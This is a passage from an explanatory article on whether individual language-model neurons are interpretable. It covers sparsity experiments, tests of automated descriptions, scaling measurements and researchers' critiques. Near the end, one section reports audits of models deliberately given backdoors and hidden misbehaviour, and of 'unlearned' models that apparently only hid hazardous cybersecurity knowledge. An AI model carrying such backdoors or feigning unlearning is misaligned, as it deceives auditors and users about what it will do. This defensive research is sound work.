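What counts as one job is also a matter of judgement. The InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars had long been the standard example of a neuron with two jobs. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now believes that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron has one job, although its top images may be the same as before. Almost any two things have something in common, so finding a shared property isn't enough to show that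 a neuron has one job. A further test would be whether the neuron responds to V shapes on other objects and ignores cats and cars without one.

Cammarata describes the score as a rough pointer, which he kept because early reviewers wanted a number. He reports similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, including some with trillions of weights. Llama 3.1 8B has about 918,000 poles, so even a remainder of 2–4% would be 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

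### Removing the weak activations

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to his essay. They described three ways neurons could have been the wrong unit of study. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role. They might respond strongly to such a wide range of inputs that no short description covers them. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires. The group tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

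Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. At each token, the experts chosen in a layer have 4,096 neurons. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability the model gives the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

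This result partly justifies judging neurons by their strong activations. If the weak ones had carried much of the information, a description that ignored them would have missed much of what the model does. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so it can hide rare failures. If the loss doubled on one token in 1,000 and stayed the same on the others, the average would rise by only about 0.1%.

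### Roles instead of topics

The group then traced which earlier parts of the model caused a neuron's strong activations and which later parts used the neuron's output. They sorted activations with similar connections into "modes". Activations on two passages about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same role in both.

Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of the effect. The others had a few modes that the method could tell apart. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

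It is better to count a neuron's roles by its modes than by a list of topics, because modes depend more on how the model uses the neuron and less on whether a person sees a resemblance between two texts. But someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode, and a looser standard produces fewer modes.

### Testing the descriptions

In the last part of the study, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues tested these descriptions in several ways, each checking something different.

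In the detection test, a second language model received a description of a neuron and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the passages in which the neuron didn't fire were random text. Random text makes the test easier because it rarely comes close to the neuron's subject. For example, if a neuron fires only on Colorado but its description is "US states", the judge could still score well because few random passages mention any state.

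| Passages in which the neuron doesn't fire | Firing passages judged correctly | Other passages judged correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text, one of the 50 mentioning another state | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 99% |
| Passages about other states | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |

The same wrong description scores almost perfectly in the first case and no better than guessing in the second. The 2023 scores had a similar weakness because they also relied partly on random texts. An accuracy of 95% therefore shows that the descriptions usually get the general subject right, but not that their scope is right.

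The simulation test requires more precision. The judge uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and the experimenters replace the real activations with these predictions. They then compare the resulting loss with the loss when the neuron is ablated. For strong activations, the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablation.

The percentage is a share of the most that a replacement could restore, which may be less than the total damage. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and a replacement could restore at most 0.008 of that. A simulation that lowers the loss by 0.0058 then recovers 73% of the restorable damage but 58% of all of it. This is still much stronger evidence than the detection result, because a description that covered all US states would make the simulated neuron fire in the wrong places and raise the loss.

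The agents' descriptions also let the judge write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description has to capture what drives the neuron to make this possible, since an accidental correlation in the collection would be unlikely to produce stronger activations. But a successful text shows only that the description contains one strong trigger, and this test would not reveal any unrelated triggers the neuron might have.

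Together, the tests support descriptions of strong activations much better than they support complete descriptions of neurons. Tigges and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that the model depends more on stronger activations and that they can describe these more precisely. The results come from the group that proposed the hypothesis, and the sparsity figures come from only one model.

### What a neuron adds

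Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic (Shone through its Fellows programme), published similar conclusions in late November 2026. They used the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still add the same thing each time, as the "John" neuron in Llama does. A neuron that added two unrelated concepts at once would be more troublesome. If its output vector mixed the directions for "piano" and "tax", every strong activation would push the model towards both, and later layers would have to cancel whichever didn't fit. Superposition in the neurons could produce such mixtures.

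Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure describes individual cases, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have a single trigger, or that a neuron's two poles add related things. It also depends on the J-lens, which can identify only concepts that fit in one token and gives mostly noise in a model's early layers. If a neuron added "John" along with grammatical information that has no word of its own, a list of words would show only "John".

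They also found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This answers an old objection to studying single neurons, which is that if every layer used its own code, a researcher couldn't tell whether neurons in layers 10 and 20 were adding the same thing. A direct test is to move a neuron's output to a different layer and check whether it has a similar effect there. The agreement is only approximate, which may be why the J-lens still benefits from a separate table for each layer.

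### Facts that many neurons share

Third, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which confirms the older observation that facts are distributed across neurons. But these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can interpret them individually.

Suppose a model can identify "John" as the author of the fourth Gospel by three routes: through neurons for the Gospels, neurons for the apostles, and neurons for names in the New Testament. Any two of these routes may be enough to make "John" the model's top prediction. If so, ablating one neuron, or even a whole route, leaves the answer unchanged, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the ablated neurons don't contribute to it.

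Given this redundancy, the single neuron in the capitals experiment seems less typical. It contributed to naming a capital, a step all 50 questions shared, whereas the model may be able to retrieve knowledge of a particular city or state by several routes.

A distributed fact is hard to delete even if every neuron is readable. All the routes to it have to be found, and the neurons on them probably also serve other facts. Ablating every neuron related to the apostles would remove much more than the model's knowledge of who wrote one Gospel.

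### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

If descriptions of neurons are accurate, it should be possible to choose a neuron for a job by reading its description. Shone and Dunlap tested this in a second study on open models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings, without any training on labelled examples.

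| Task | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually less good |
| Steering a model's behaviour | Trained steering methods | About as good |

Steering with a neuron means adding its output vector to the residual stream. This works about as well as a trained method, which is a useful check on the J-lens readings because the chosen vectors changed the model's behaviour as intended. The weaker result in detection is less surprising, since a trained classifier can combine many signals and adjust its boundary to the examples, while a neuron's incoming weights were trained only to predict the next token. Training a classifier is therefore usually better when there are enough labelled examples. Neurons are more attractive when there are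 none, for instance because nobody yet knows what harmful behaviour to look for.

Auditors often face that situation. Shone and Dunlap took models that other researchers had deliberately given hidden problems and compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some of these models had backdoors, behaviours that only a certain trigger sets off. Others misbehaved broadly after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The retrained models had mostly reused functions that neurons already had from their original training, so descriptions of the original neurons remained useful.

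Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that were supposed to have "unlearned" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, meaning that they had been trained to lose it. Developers usually check unlearning by asking the model questions, but wrong answers don't prove that the knowledge is gone. Most of the unlearning methods in the study appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how. The methods whose effects generalised seemed to rely on something like a backdoor, in which certain inputs trigger the failure to answer.

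### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron processes every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

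In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
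| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column doesn't show which one grows fastest. The budget also gets stricter as models improve, because a rise of 2.9% is 0.087 for a loss of 3 but only 0.058 for a loss of 2. Larger models usually have lower losses, which may account for some of the increase.

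These counts are much higher than the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit because the neurons in the scaling study had to preserve nearly everything the model predicts about ordinary text, while the circuit only had to preserve one preference between two verb forms. A researcher may be able to explain one behaviour with a few hundred neurons, but a full account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve hundreds of thousands, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

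The 92.2% figure also looks less impressive when all of the model's active neurons are counted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai, Tigges and colleagues' rule keeps about 18% of all active neurons, compared with 7.8% in the chosen experts. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same budget.

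Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The router, which assigns tokens to experts, gives each expert only some of the text. If one expert receives mostly programming code, its neurons will seem to specialise in code even if they would respond just as readily to poetry. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore came from the sorting of tokens. The study didn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not hold there.

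These measurements don't show whether the neurons are readable, because a model could need 1,000 or 286,000 neurons per token whether or not they have clear descriptions. At the end of November, inneratom-ai was planning a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### How other researchers responded

Cammarata's 26,000-word essay drew an enthusiastic response, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. *MIT Technology Review* asked several other researchers about it for an article published on 19 October 2026, before the Goodfire group and Shone and Dunlap had published their experiments. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary of the article, three of them doubted that the essay had changed the overall picture.

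Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the hypothesis that strong activations have describable roles was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. His first objection is now somewhat weaker, because the November studies tested the hypothesis by removing activations, simulating neurons and moving their outputs, and the results mostly supported it. His second objection still has to be answered, because good descriptions of neurons don't explain how thousands of them work together.

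Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Someone could know the main function of 90% of poles and still not know why a model produced a particular word.

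Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the study of modular addition, said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the big picture of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. The November tests do not rule out this objection. A description that separates a neuron's triggers from random text is readable in one sense, but it would not be enough for an engineer who needs to know whether the neuron will fire on an unusual input.

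In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) also raises the problem of unusual inputs. The post praises the Goodfire studies but points out that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, including ones outside the training data. Tests that use average loss or random passages mostly measure ordinary behaviour. Weak activations that hardly matter in ordinary text might matter on a rare prompt, and a neuron with one mode in a large collection of text might show a second in a situation missing from it. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' models, whose architectures are secret. Shone and Dunlap's audits partly address the concern about unexpected situations, because they looked for behaviour that the models'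 developers had hidden on purpose, but these were small test cases whose builders knew the answers.

Cammarata has accepted some of the criticism. He told *MIT Technology Review* that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that the news was limited and not a full solution. He also said that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.
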